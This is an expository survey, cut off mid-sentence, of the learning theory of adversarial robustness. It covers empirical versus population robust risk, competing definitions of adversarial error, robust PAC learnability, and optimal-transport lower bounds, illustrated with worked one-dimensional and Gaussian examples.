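# Robustness to adversarial perturbations over a data distribution and on a finite sample

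## Classifiers, perturbations and the two ways to count robust errors

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label when someone slightly alters its input to make it fail. A classifier is any rule that assigns labels to inputs, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email, or a digit from 0 to 9 to a scanned image. Researchers have studied attacks on classifiers for more than two decades, and the subject drew wide attention after work on image classifiers in 2013 and 2015, as Hanneke and Shaeiri recount in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026). That work showed that accurate neural networks can give a different label after a change too small for a person to notice. The altered input is called an adversarial example. A common example is a stop sign defaced slightly so that a self-driving car classifies it as a yield sign.

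Calling a classifier robust requires specifying the inputs on which it is robust. One can check a finite list of labelled examples already collected, or ask about future inputs, which statistical theory treats as draws from a probability distribution. The two checks can give very different results. In the small example below, a classifier withstands every permitted alteration of every point on the list but still fails on a fifth of future inputs.

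### The data, the adversary and the loss

An example is a pair (x, y) of an input x and its label y. The data distribution D is a probability distribution over such pairs, so it determines how often each kind of input occurs and with which label. Nobody observes D directly. A learner gets a sample S of n pairs drawn independently from D. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) illustrates this with MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of digits, whose 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images are two samples from one distribution of handwriting. A footnote adds that, strictly, this is the handwriting of American employees and high-school students, so the phrase "the distribution" can hide assumptions about where the data came from.

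The perturbation map U assigns to each input x a set U(x) of altered inputs that the adversary may submit in its place. Often U(x) is a ball of radius r around x. For images, the usual ball lets every pixel value change by at most r. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.031 as a typical radius for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. This is about 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. The theory needs much less structure than a ball. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) requires only that U(x) be nonempty. It also distinguishes this problem from the corruption of training data. Here the training sample S is clean, and the adversary acts only after training.

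The robust loss of a classifier f on an example (x, y) is 1 if f assigns a label other than y to one or more inputs in U(x), regardless of how many, and 0 otherwise.

Averaging this loss gives the robust risk, and the average can run over any distribution P of labelled examples:

$$R_U(f;P)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{z\in U(x)}\mathbf{1}\{f(z)\neq y\}\Big].$$

The supremum over z is the adversary's choice; the expectation is the weighting of the inputs. With P equal to D, the formula gives the population robust risk, which is the expected robust loss on a new example. Now let P be the distribution that puts weight 1/n on each of the n sample points. The expectation turns into a plain average,

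$$R_U(f;S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \sup_{z\in U(x_i)}\mathbf{1}\{f(z)\neq y_i\},$$

and this is the empirical robust risk. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, writes a dataset in just this way, as a distribution made of point masses, and Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, keeps one symbol for both risks and changes only its second argument. The population robust risk minus the empirical robust risk on the training sample is the robust generalization gap. If the adversary can do nothing, so that U(x) contains x alone, both risks reduce to ordinary error rates.

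The two notions therefore use the same classifier and adversary, and differ only in how they weight the inputs. The population risk depends on an unknown D, whereas the empirical risk is a finite sum over known points. Even that sum is hard to evaluate, because each term requires a search through U(x), and Mu and Lim put the number of neighbours of a single MNIST image at over 10^200. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, a common piecewise-linear unit. In practice, experimenters run an attack, a heuristic search for a bad z. An attack may miss a bad z that exists, so the share of points that survive it is only an upper bound on the share that are truly robust. A certificate, a condition that rules out every bad z, gives a lower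 bound. Robust accuracy measured by attacking a test set therefore approximates D with a finite sample and the supremum with a limited search.

### A one-dimensional example

In one dimension the search is trivial and we can compute every quantity exactly. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the correct label is 1 for inputs of at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the adversary can move any input by up to r = 0.1. We draw five examples from D, with inputs 0.05, 0.21 and 0.38 labeled 0, and 0.67 and 0.90 labeled 1. The classifier outputs 1 for inputs of at least 0.52 and 0 otherwise.

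| Input | Label | Range open to the adversary | Distance to 0.52 | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.21 | 0 | 0.11 to 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0.38 | 0 | 0.28 to 0.48 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 1 | 0.57 to 0.77 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.38 | 0 |

No range reaches across 0.52, so the empirical robust risk is 0.

Under a uniform distribution, the population robust risk is the length of the region where some allowed perturbation makes the classifier wrong. Inputs from 0.42 up to 0.5 have label 0, and the adversary can move them to 0.52 or above, which contributes 0.08. Inputs from 0.5 up to 0.62 have label 1. The classifier already gets those below 0.52 wrong, and the adversary can move the rest below 0.52, so this region contributes 0.12. The population robust risk and the robust generalization gap are therefore both 0.20, while the classifier's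 ordinary error is only 0.02.

Samples like this one are common. If someone fixes the threshold at 0.52 before seeing any data, each point lands in the vulnerable strip with probability 0.2, so all five points miss it with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33. Over many samples, the empirical robust risk of that fixed classifier averages 0.20. But when someone uses the sample to choose the threshold, the empirical robust risk on that sample tends to understate the chosen classifier's risk over the distribution. Every threshold above 0.48 and up to 0.57 has zero empirical robust risk on these five points, and a rule that minimizes this risk will pick one of them. A fresh test sample is also finite, but it does not have this bias as long as nobody has used it to choose the classifier.

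Choosing a different threshold would not have helped, because every threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 has a population robust risk of exactly 0.20 and no threshold has a lower one. The gap in this example comes from a sample with no points near the class boundary, where D puts a fifth of its weight.

### Robustness radius and astuteness

The fourth column of the table gives the classifier's robustness radius at x, which is the distance from x to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. For the threshold at 0.52, it is the distance from x to 0.52. No attack that moves x by less than this radius can change the label.

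Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, point out that only a constant classifier can have a large robustness radius at every input, since any other classifier has inputs close to its decision boundary. They therefore define the robustness of f at radius r as the probability that an input drawn from the data distribution has a robustness radius of at least r.

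This definition leaves out the label y because a radius describes only whether the classifier's output stays the same. A classifier that outputs 0 for everything is perfectly robust in this sense, but it is wrong half the time in the example above. Astuteness, which does use the label, is the probability that the classifier is correct on a random example and gives the same output everywhere within radius r of it. When U(x) is the ball of radius r around x, astuteness equals 1 minus the population robust risk. Yang and colleagues also call it robust accuracy.

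Moving the threshold shows the two measures coming apart. At 0.52 both are 0.80. At 0.70, the inputs with a radius of at least 0.1 are those up to 0.6 and those from 0.8 upward, so robustness is still 0.80. But the classifier now stably assigns the wrong label between 0.5 and 0.6, and astuteness falls to 0.70. (An input at distance exactly r from the boundary can count as robust under one paper's definition and not under another's. For a continuous distribution such ties have probability zero, though on a finite sample they could in principle matter.)

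### From a sample to a classifier

So far the classifier has been given. Learning theory studies how to choose one, usually from a fixed class H of candidates, such as all thresholds on the line or all neural networks of a certain architecture. Robust empirical risk minimization, or RERM, chooses a classifier in H with the lowest empirical robust risk. On the five points above, it could return 0.52 or any other threshold whose empirical robust risk is zero.

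Exact RERM is usually infeasible for neural networks. Adversarial training approximates it by searching for a damaging perturbation of each training example and adjusting the network's parameters to fit the perturbed version as well. Theorists often treat RERM as a black box that returns an exact solution, so they can study what a perfect minimizer would achieve before considering how to compute one.

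The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the standard measure of how flexible H is. It is the size of the largest set of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1. They can give a single point either label, but for two points no threshold of this kind outputs 1 on the left one and 0 on the right one. Intervals, which output 1 inside and 0 outside, have VC dimension 2. They can label two points in all four ways, but with three points they can't output 1 on the outer two and 0 on the middle one, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one.

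A proper learner must output a member of H, whereas an improper learner may output any classifier. Improper learners usually leave H by taking a majority vote of its members. For example, the majority vote of the intervals from 0.1 to 0.8, from 0.1 to 0.3 and from 0.6 to 0.8 outputs 1 on the two shorter intervals but not between them, where only the longest interval outputs 1, so the vote is not itself an interval. In ordinary learning, leaving H is largely unnecessary, because minimizing the empirical error within H works for every class of finite VC dimension. With an adversary, it can be essential, because Montasser and colleagues constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that an improper learner can learn robustly but no proper learner can.

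Results also depend on the assumptions about D. In the realizable setting, some classifier in H has a population robust risk of zero. The agnostic setting drops that assumption, and the learner only has to come close to the best classifier in H. Which setting applies depends on both the adversary and the data. In the one-dimensional example, a threshold at 0.5 makes no ordinary errors, so the problem is realizable without an adversary. With r = 0.1, the best threshold has risk 0.20, so the problem is agnostic. If D never produced an input between 0.4 and 0.6, the threshold at 0.5 would withstand every perturbation and the problem would be realizable again.

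These pieces combine into the kind of guarantee that most of the theory aims for. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a framework that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A learner A is a robust PAC learner for H and U if for every accuracy ε and every failure probability δ, both between 0 and 1, there is a sample size m such that, for every distribution D and every n ≥ m,

$$\Pr_{S\sim D^n}\Big[R_U(A(S);D)\ \le\ \inf_{h\in H}R_U(h;D)+\varepsilon\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

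In the realizable setting the infimum is zero, so the population robust risk must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample complexity is the smallest m for which some learner succeeds.

The sample appears in this formula only as the learner's input. The risk on both sides is the population risk, so a low empirical robust risk helps only if it can be shown to imply a low population robust risk. The probability 1 − δ is over the draw of the sample, so the guarantee can fail for a misleading S, with probability at most δ. Because m may depend on H, U, ε and δ but not on D, the guarantee is distribution-free, and a single distribution on which it fails is enough to refute it. For thresholds in the example, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the guarantee would mean that, with probability at least 0.99, the learner returns a classifier whose population robust risk is at most 0.25.

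### Three meanings of "distributional robustness"

Researchers use "distributional robustness" and close variants of it to mean at least three different things, sometimes within the same small group.

In one use, "distributional" robustness means robustness measured over D instead of over particular data. Yang and colleagues use the word this way. They found that differently labelled images in four standard datasets are far apart compared with the usual perturbation radii, and they proved that a robust and accurate classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. They warned that the measurements concern actual images while the theorem concerns the whole support of a distribution, so perfect distributional robustness does not follow without also assuming that the images represent the support. Measured over D, the threshold at 0.52 in the running example has a robust risk of 0.20.

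Wang and colleagues mean something else. Within a framework that they model on the split between bias and variance, distributional robustness is the limit of a training procedure's expected robustness as the number of training examples grows without bound:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}_{S_n\sim D}\big[\Pr_{x}(\rho(A(S_n),x)\ge r)\big],$$

where ρ is the robustness radius and S_n is a sample of size n. They contrast it with finite-sample robustness, the behaviour of the same procedure at a given n. This is a property of a learning procedure, not of any single classifier. A procedure that puts the threshold halfway between the highest input labelled 0 and the lowest labelled 1 would settle at 0.5 in the example, and its distributional robustness at radius 0.1 would be 0.80. The inputs that enter the probability come from D at every n, so even "finite-sample robustness" in this vocabulary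 is robustness over D, after training on finitely many points. It is not robustness on those points.

The oldest and most widespread use concerns a change in the distribution. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the term to the statistician Peter Huber, who coined it in 1981 for methods that remain reliable when the data contain outliers. In their own field, distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the goal is to find decisions that perform best under the worst distribution in a specified set. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, study methods trained in a source environment and then used in a different target environment. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) gives an example of such a shift, in which a misleading correlation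 holds for 95% of the training data and disappears in a balanced test set.

This kind of robustness matters even when no adversary changes individual inputs. Suppose the inputs in the example become uniformly distributed between 0.3 and 0.7 while the labelling rule stays the same. The ordinary error of the threshold at 0.52 rises from 0.02 to 0.05 because a larger share of inputs falls near the boundary. Its robust risk, which accounts for the adversary's perturbations, rises from 0.20 to 0.50.

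The meanings are easily confused, partly because an adversary who moves every input a little has in effect replaced D with another distribution. Sinha and colleagues list adversarial attacks and ordinary shifts in the inputs among the changes to the data-generating distribution that a system should withstand. The quantities are still different, and a bound on one is not automatically a bound on another. From here on, "robustness over a distribution" means low population robust risk, measured over D.

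## Which perturbed inputs count as errors

The robust loss compares the classifier's output on an altered input with the label of the original input. Other definitions compare that output with something else, and *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that the field has no universally agreed definition of adversarial risk. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, grouped the main definitions in use into three types. These can give very different numbers for the same classifier. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that confusing them leads to claims that only seem contradictory.

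### Three comparisons

Suppose a true labelling function c gives every input its correct label, including inputs that D never produces. The adversary replaces x with some z in U(x), and the classifier f outputs f(z).

- A **corrupted-instance** error occurs when f(z) ≠ c(x). Here z is a damaged copy of x, and the classifier should still recover the label of x.
- A **prediction-change** error occurs when f(z) ≠ f(x). Only the stability of the output matters.
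- An **error-region** error occurs when f(z) ≠ c(z). Here z is an input in its own right, with its own correct label, and the adversary succeeds by pushing x into the region where f is wrong.

Under each definition, the risk is the probability that a random x has at least one z in U(x) that produces the error. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the corrupted-instance risk "constant in the ball" and the error-region risk "exact in the ball".

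In the one-dimensional example, where the correct label switches from 0 to 1 at 0.5 and r = 0.1, the risks of four classifiers are:

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Corrupted instance | Prediction change | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.50 (the true labelling) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Threshold at 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Threshold at 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
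| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 |

The classifier with its threshold at 0.52 is wrong on inputs between 0.50 and 0.52. The adversary can reach that region from anywhere between 0.40 and 0.62, so the error-region risk is 0.22. The corrupted-instance risk does not count the inputs between 0.40 and 0.42. The adversary can move these just past 0.50, where the correct label becomes 1, but the classifier still outputs 0, which matches the original input's label.

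The true labelling makes no errors, so its error-region risk is zero. Its corrupted-instance risk is still 0.20, because a perturbation can move an input from 0.45 to 0.51, for example, which correctly changes the output.

### What a labelled sample can reveal

Checking a sample for prediction changes requires only the inputs and the classifier. Checking for corrupted-instance errors also requires each point's label, which the sample includes. An error-region check requires the correct label of every z the adversary could submit, and the sample contains almost none of these labels.

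If the true labelling in the example switches at 0.50, the threshold at 0.52 makes no error-region error on any of the five training points. If the true labelling switches at 0.45 instead, all five labels stay the same, but the adversary can move the point at 0.38 to 0.46, where the correct label is now 1 and the classifier outputs 0. The average error-region loss on the sample rises from 0 to 0.2, although the sample, the classifier and the adversary are unchanged. That average therefore depends partly on the labelling function and cannot be computed from the sample alone. The corrupted-instance and prediction-change averages are 0 in both cases.

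Gourdeau and colleagues point out that on a finite input space a learner could evaluate the error-region loss if it could ask for the correct label of any input it chose (membership queries). Without membership queries, Liu finds the corrupted-instance loss more convenient. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) likewise explains common practice by noting that, when the true label of a perturbed input may be unknown, one can only optimise for a constant output around each point and a correct output at the point itself.

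The adaptive loss proposed in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) has a similar difficulty. It requires f to be correct at x and to stay constant on any ball around x where an ideal reference classifier, a Bayes predictor, stays constant. This loss no longer penalises the true labelling near its own boundary. But it depends on the reference classifier, which is unknown, so estimating the loss from a sample is no longer straightforward.

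### How far the definitions diverge on conjunctions

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody compared the definitions on monotone conjunctions, which are among the simplest classes in learning theory. The input is a string of n bits, and a monotone conjunction outputs 1 exactly when every bit in some chosen set is 1. Inputs are drawn uniformly from all such strings, and the adversary flips bits. The learned conjunction h uses |h| of the bits, and the true conjunction c uses |c|. They measured robustness as the average number of flips an adversary needs to cause an error.

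Under the prediction-change definition this average is easy to derive. If all |h| relevant bits are 1, a single flip changes the output. Otherwise the adversary must turn every 0 among them into a 1, and a random string has |h|/2 such zeros on average. The exact value is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}|h| + 2^{-|h|}.$$

Corrupted-instance robustness also grows in proportion to |h|, and lies between |h|/4 and |h| + 1/2. Error-region robustness is infinite when h = c. Otherwise it lies between min(|h|, |c|)/16 and 1 + min(|h|, |c|), so a short true conjunction c keeps it low however long the learned conjunction h is.

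A standard learning algorithm, FIND-S, produces that combination. It starts with the conjunction of all n variables and deletes each variable that equals 0 in some positive training example. Diochnos and colleagues ran it with n = 100 and 7,232 training examples, 500 times for each of 30 sizes of the true conjunction. When the true conjunction had 20 or more variables, fewer than one string in a million was positive, so the training data almost never contained a positive example. The algorithm therefore deleted nothing and returned the conjunction of all 100 variables. This hypothesis had a tiny ordinary error. Its prediction-change and corrupted-instance robustness were both about 50 flips, but its error-region robustness was only about |c|/2, or 10 flips for a true conjunction of 20 variables.

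The gap arises because the adversary must set all 100 bits to 1 to change the learned conjunction's output, but only the 20 relevant bits to reach the error region. About half of those 20 are already 1. Once they all are, the correct label becomes 1 while the classifier still returns 0. A second algorithm in the same experiments produced short conjunctions, and the three measures were much closer together.

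Diochnos and colleagues argue from this that the error-region definition should be the default, because it alone guarantees that the altered input is misclassified. They treat the other two as possible approximations when the true labels of altered inputs are unavailable. Conjunctions provide a good argument against the corrupted-instance risk. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, proves that under the uniform distribution, with one flip allowed, every monotone conjunction has a higher corrupted-instance risk than the classifier that always outputs 0. With three variables, the true conjunction has risk 1/2, because an eighth of strings are positive and can become negative, and another three eighths are one flip away from positive. Always outputting 0 has risk 1/8, so a learner that minimised this risk would choose the constant classifier over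 the true conjunction.

### Learning under the error-region definition

The true labelling always has zero error-region risk, but a learner may need too many examples to find it or something close to it. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues call a class trivial if it contains at most two functions and these disagree on every input, so that one labelled example tells them apart. They proved that no non-trivial class on n-bit strings can be learned robustly from a number of examples polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ if the guarantee must hold for every distribution, even when the adversary can flip only one bit. This is true even for improper learners with unlimited computing time.

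The simplest case uses "dictators", functions that copy one bit of the input. A coin toss decides whether the true label is the first bit or the second, and D produces only strings in which these two bits agree. A sample of any size therefore has the same labels whichever way the coin fell. At test time the adversary flips the first bit. The two candidate functions then disagree, so any output is wrong for one of them. The error-region risks of any classifier against the two candidates therefore add up to at least 1, and its expected risk over the coin toss is at least 1/2. Ordinary learning is easy here, because copying either bit gives zero ordinary error. The proof of the general theorem uses a distribution in which every string is possible. Two functions in the class will probably agree on the whole sample, but nearly every input is one bit flip away from an input on which they disagree.

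One can fairly object that a string whose first two bits differ is not a meaningful input in this problem, and Gourdeau says as much about duplicated features. The positive results rule such distributions out. They assume that D is log-Lipschitz, meaning that flipping one bit changes the probability of a string by at most a constant factor. The uniform distribution qualifies. Under this assumption, Gourdeau and colleagues showed that the FIND-S procedure robustly learns monotone conjunctions against an adversary who flips up to about log n bits. The proof has two cases:

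- If the true conjunction is short, positive examples are common enough for the learner to delete every superfluous variable and recover the conjunction exactly.
- If it is long, positive strings are so rare that log n flips seldom produce one. The learned conjunction contains all the true variables, so it can be wrong only on positive strings.

*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) obtains positive results for decision lists, which are ordered if-then rules, under the same kind of assumption.

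When an adversary can flip more than log n bits, conjunctions become hard to learn robustly even under the uniform distribution. Suppose the adversary can flip ρ bits and there are two possible target conjunctions, each of 2ρ variables, with no variable in common. A sample of moderate size will probably contain only 0 labels under either conjunction, so a learner cannot tell them apart. Yet from nearly half of all strings, the adversary can reach a string that satisfies one conjunction and not the other. Gourdeau used this to prove a lower bound on sample size that is exponential in ρ. For ρ = 10 and strings of at least 40 bits, the bound exceeds 2^17, or about 131,000 examples, whereas the number needed for ordinary learning of conjunctions grows only linearly with n.

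Gourdeau also studied learners that can obtain labels outside the sample. Asking for the labels of individual points near the training data does not remove the exponential dependence on ρ under the uniform distribution. A stronger oracle reports whether the learner's hypothesis is correct throughout a ball around a training point, and returns a counterexample if not. When the ball is as large as the adversary's, robust empirical risk minimization works for every distribution. With any smaller ball, distribution-free learning is again impossible for a wide variety of classes.

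### Why this does not contradict the positive results

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, for every distribution and every perturbation map. Hanneke and Shaeiri later showed that this takes no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. Dictators on n bits have finite VC dimension, so the 2019 result appears to contradict the claim that they are not robustly learnable.

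The positive theorems use the corrupted-instance loss, under which the required output for a training example (x, y) is y on the whole of U(x). The learner can therefore add every altered input in U(x) to its training data with the label y. Under the error-region definition, the learner would not know whether y is the correct label for those inputs.

The definitions also set different standards for a robust learner, whose risk must be within ε of the lowest risk in the class. Flipping the bit that a dictator copies always changes its output, so every dictator has a corrupted-instance risk of 1 under every distribution, and any classifier meets the requirement. Under the error-region definition, the true dictator has risk 0, so the learner's risk must be at most ε.

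The meaning of "realizable" changes with the definition of error. For Gourdeau and colleagues, it means that the true labelling belongs to the class. In the corrupted-instance theorems, it means that some member of the class has zero robust risk. This is a much stronger condition on D, and dictators never satisfy it.

### When the definitions coincide

A corrupted-instance error at x is the same as a prediction-change error if f is correct at x, and the same as an error-region error if the true label is constant on U(x). All three definitions therefore agree at x when both conditions hold.

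This also limits how far apart the risks can be. The corrupted-instance and prediction-change risks differ by at most the ordinary error, and in the table they differ by exactly that much for the classifier that always outputs 0. The corrupted-instance and error-region risks differ by at most the probability that the adversary can change the true label. That probability is 0.20 in the example, and the two risks differ by exactly 0.20 for the true labelling.

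Results about prediction changes are therefore still useful when they come with an accuracy guarantee. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) gives an algorithm that controls both the ordinary error and the probability that an input lies within r of a change in output. The corrupted-instance risk is at most the sum of the two.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) consider the three definitions nearly equivalent when an image classifier is highly accurate and the perturbations are small. This is reasonable as long as the perturbations are too small to change what the image shows. Gourdeau's counterexample is a handwritten 3 that a little extra ink turns into an 8.

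When a perturbation can change the true label, the corrupted-instance risk overstates the harm. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) treats this risk as an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks that preserve the label. For the threshold at 0.52, only inputs between 0.50 and 0.62 are vulnerable to these attacks, so the label-preserving risk is 0.12, compared with a corrupted-instance risk of 0.20.

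From here on, "error" means a corrupted-instance error, as in the original definition of the robust loss. The given labels are then enough to define the empirical robust risk. However, even the true labelling can have a positive robust risk, so a positive value does not necessarily mean that the classifier is flawed.

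## The lowest robust error a distribution allows

In the one-dimensional example, every threshold has a population robust risk of at least 0.20. Some other kind of classifier, perhaps one that gives each label several separate intervals, might still do better. The adversarial Bayes risk settles the matter. It is the lowest population robust risk that any classifier can have,

$$R^*_U(D)=\inf_f R_U(f;D),$$

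where f ranges over all measurable functions and not just over a class H. A classifier that attains this minimum is an adversarial Bayes classifier. If the adversary can do nothing, R* is the ordinary Bayes risk, the error that remains even for someone who knows D, because the same input sometimes comes with different labels.

R* depends only on D and U, so neither more data nor a better algorithm can lower it. The realizable setting is possible only when R* is zero. In the agnostic setting, the best classifier in H has robust error of at least R*.

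### Pairing inputs with opposite labels

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) starts from two inputs x and x′ with opposite labels whose sets U(x) and U(x′) share a point z. Whatever label the classifier gives z is wrong for one of them, so the robust losses on the two examples add up to at least 1. If the sets are balls of radius r, they share a point whenever the inputs are at most 2r apart, since the adversary can move both inputs to the midpoint.

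To turn this into a bound on the robust risk, suppose the two labels are equally likely, and let p₀ and p₁ be the distributions of inputs with label 0 and label 1. A coupling π of p₀ and p₁ is a joint distribution of pairs (x, x′) in which x follows p₀ and x′ follows p₁. If π puts probability m on pairs at most 2r apart, the two losses in a pair add up to at least m on average. This average is twice the robust risk, so every classifier has a robust risk of at least m/2.

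The best bound comes from the coupling with the most close pairs. Finding it is an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Here a move of up to 2r is free and any longer move costs 1. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that the resulting bound is exact:

$$R^*_r(D)=\tfrac12\big(1-C_r(p_0,p_1)\big),\qquad C_r(p_0,p_1)=\inf_{\pi}\Pr_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\big[d(x,x')>2r\big].$$

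With r = 0, C is the total variation distance between the classes, and the formula gives the ordinary Bayes risk.

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, gave a shorter proof. It uses Strassen's theorem, which expresses the same transport cost through sets instead of couplings:

$$C_r(p_0,p_1)=\sup_A\big\{p_1(A)-p_0(A^{2r})\big\},$$

where A is a closed set and A^s contains every point within distance s of A. Each A yields a classifier that outputs 1 on A^r and 0 elsewhere. Inputs in A with label 1 are safe, because the adversary cannot move them out of A^r. Inputs outside A^{2r} with label 0 are safe too, because the adversary cannot move them into A^r. The robust risk of this classifier is therefore at most ½(1 − p₁(A) + p₀(A^{2r})), and the best choice of A brings it down to the lower bound. (On a finite set of points, the formula reduces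 to a classical theorem about matchings in graphs.)

In the running example, the pairing matches each label-0 input between 0.3 and 0.5 with the label-1 input that is 0.2 higher. It pairs 0.45 with 0.65, for instance, and the adversary can move both to 0.55. These pairs cover 40% of each class, so every classifier has a robust risk of at least 0.20. Thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6 achieve this value, so they are optimal among all classifiers.

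For other radii, the same pairing gives a lowest risk of 2r, up to a maximum of 0.5. At r = 0.25, the pairing covers both classes completely, so no classifier does better than a constant one. More generally, Pydi and Jog proved that on bounded data, classifiers can do no better than chance if and only if p₀ can be turned into p₁ without moving any mass farther than 2r.

The pairing also gives the adversary an attack, which is to raise the paired label-0 inputs by 0.1 and lower the paired label-1 inputs by 0.1. Both groups then spread evenly over the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, and even a classifier designed against this attack gets half of them wrong, for a risk of 0.20. The risk here is the same whether the adversary or the classifier moves first. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* describes the general result as a Nash equilibrium between the two, and extends the transport formula to classes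 of unequal frequency. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) credits Pydi and Jog with the first such theorem and removes their assumption that the classes have densities.

### When several classifiers are optimal

The thresholds 0.4 and 0.6 are both optimal in the example, although they classify a fifth of all inputs differently. Optimal classifiers can also differ at points more than r from the data. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) points out that a classifier's outputs there do not affect its robust risk. The optimal attack can be unique even when the optimal classifier is not. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) proves that there is exactly one optimal attack when the classes have densities and the adversary's cost function meets certain conditions.

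Having several optima matters for training. Gradient methods cannot minimize the number of errors, so practitioners use a surrogate, a continuous loss applied to a real-valued score whose sign determines the label. Minimizing one of the usual surrogates also minimizes the error rate when there is no adversary, but it may not minimize the robust error when there is one. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) uses the transport duality to determine when it fails.

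*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) gives the condition as uniqueness "up to degeneracy", which means that for any two adversarial Bayes classifiers, every classifier that agrees with both wherever they agree with each other is also optimal. For a family of surrogates that includes every convex one, minimizing the surrogate reliably minimizes the robust risk if and only if this condition holds.

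The running example violates it. A classifier that outputs 1 above 0.6 and also between 0.45 and 0.50 matches both thresholds wherever the two agree, but its robust risk is 0.35.

Here, scores can nearly minimize a surrogate loss and still have high robust risk, even when D is fully known. Suppose the scores are large and positive above 0.6, large and negative below 0.4, and almost zero in between. Such scores can come arbitrarily close to the minimum of the hinge loss, a standard convex surrogate. But if the small scores in the middle alternate rapidly in sign, the adversary can find a wrong label near almost every input from 0.3 to 0.7. The robust risk is then close to 0.40, twice the optimum.

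### Two Gaussian classes

Now let the inputs be vectors of any dimension. Inputs with label 1 follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ, inputs with label −1 follow one with mean −μ, and both have unit variance in every direction. The labels are equally likely, and μ lies at distance 2 from the origin. The adversary can move an input by up to 0.5 in Euclidean (l2) distance.

The natural classifier divides the space halfway between the means. Without an adversary, it errs when the noise pushes an input more than 2 units towards the other mean. The probability of this is Q(2), or 2.3%, where Q is the upper tail of the standard normal distribution. With an adversary, the noise only has to push the input 1.5 units, and the error rises to Q(1.5), or 6.7%.

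No classifier does better, because the adversary can shift every input by 0.5 towards the other class. This leaves two Gaussians with means at distance 1.5 from the origin, and the ordinary Bayes risk of that pair is Q(1.5). Bhagoji and colleagues call this coupling "translate and pair in place". In general, the lowest robust error is Q(‖μ‖ − r) when r < ‖μ‖ and 1/2 otherwise, a formula that does not include the dimension.

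### Concentration of measure in high dimensions

Another argument is that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions. It has three premises. First, the classifier makes mistakes on some set E of probability α. Second, the input distribution is concentrated, meaning that every set of probability α lies within distance r of almost all inputs. Third, the adversary succeeds whenever it can move an input into E. An adversary that can move inputs by up to r therefore succeeds on almost all of them, whichever classifier is used.

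For standard Gaussian inputs, a classical inequality measures how strong the effect is. If E has probability α, the set of points within Euclidean distance r of E has probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)+r\big),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Half-spaces attain this minimum. An error set of probability 1% therefore lies within distance 4 of at least 95% of inputs. In 10,000 dimensions a typical input has length 100, so a shift of 4 is small by comparison. For α = 2.3% and r = 0.5, on the other hand, the formula gives 6.7%, the same modest rise as in the two-class calculation. High dimension matters because inputs are long compared with the shift that reaches E, and not because the shift itself becomes shorter.

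**The definition of error.** The third premise is the error-region definition. Under that definition the true labelling has an empty error set, so the argument does not apply to it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, avoid this restriction by keeping the original label as the standard. They take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the space and expand the region where it outputs anything else. On the unit sphere in n dimensions, a random input from that class is misclassified, or lies within distance r (along the surface) of a point with a different output, with probability at least

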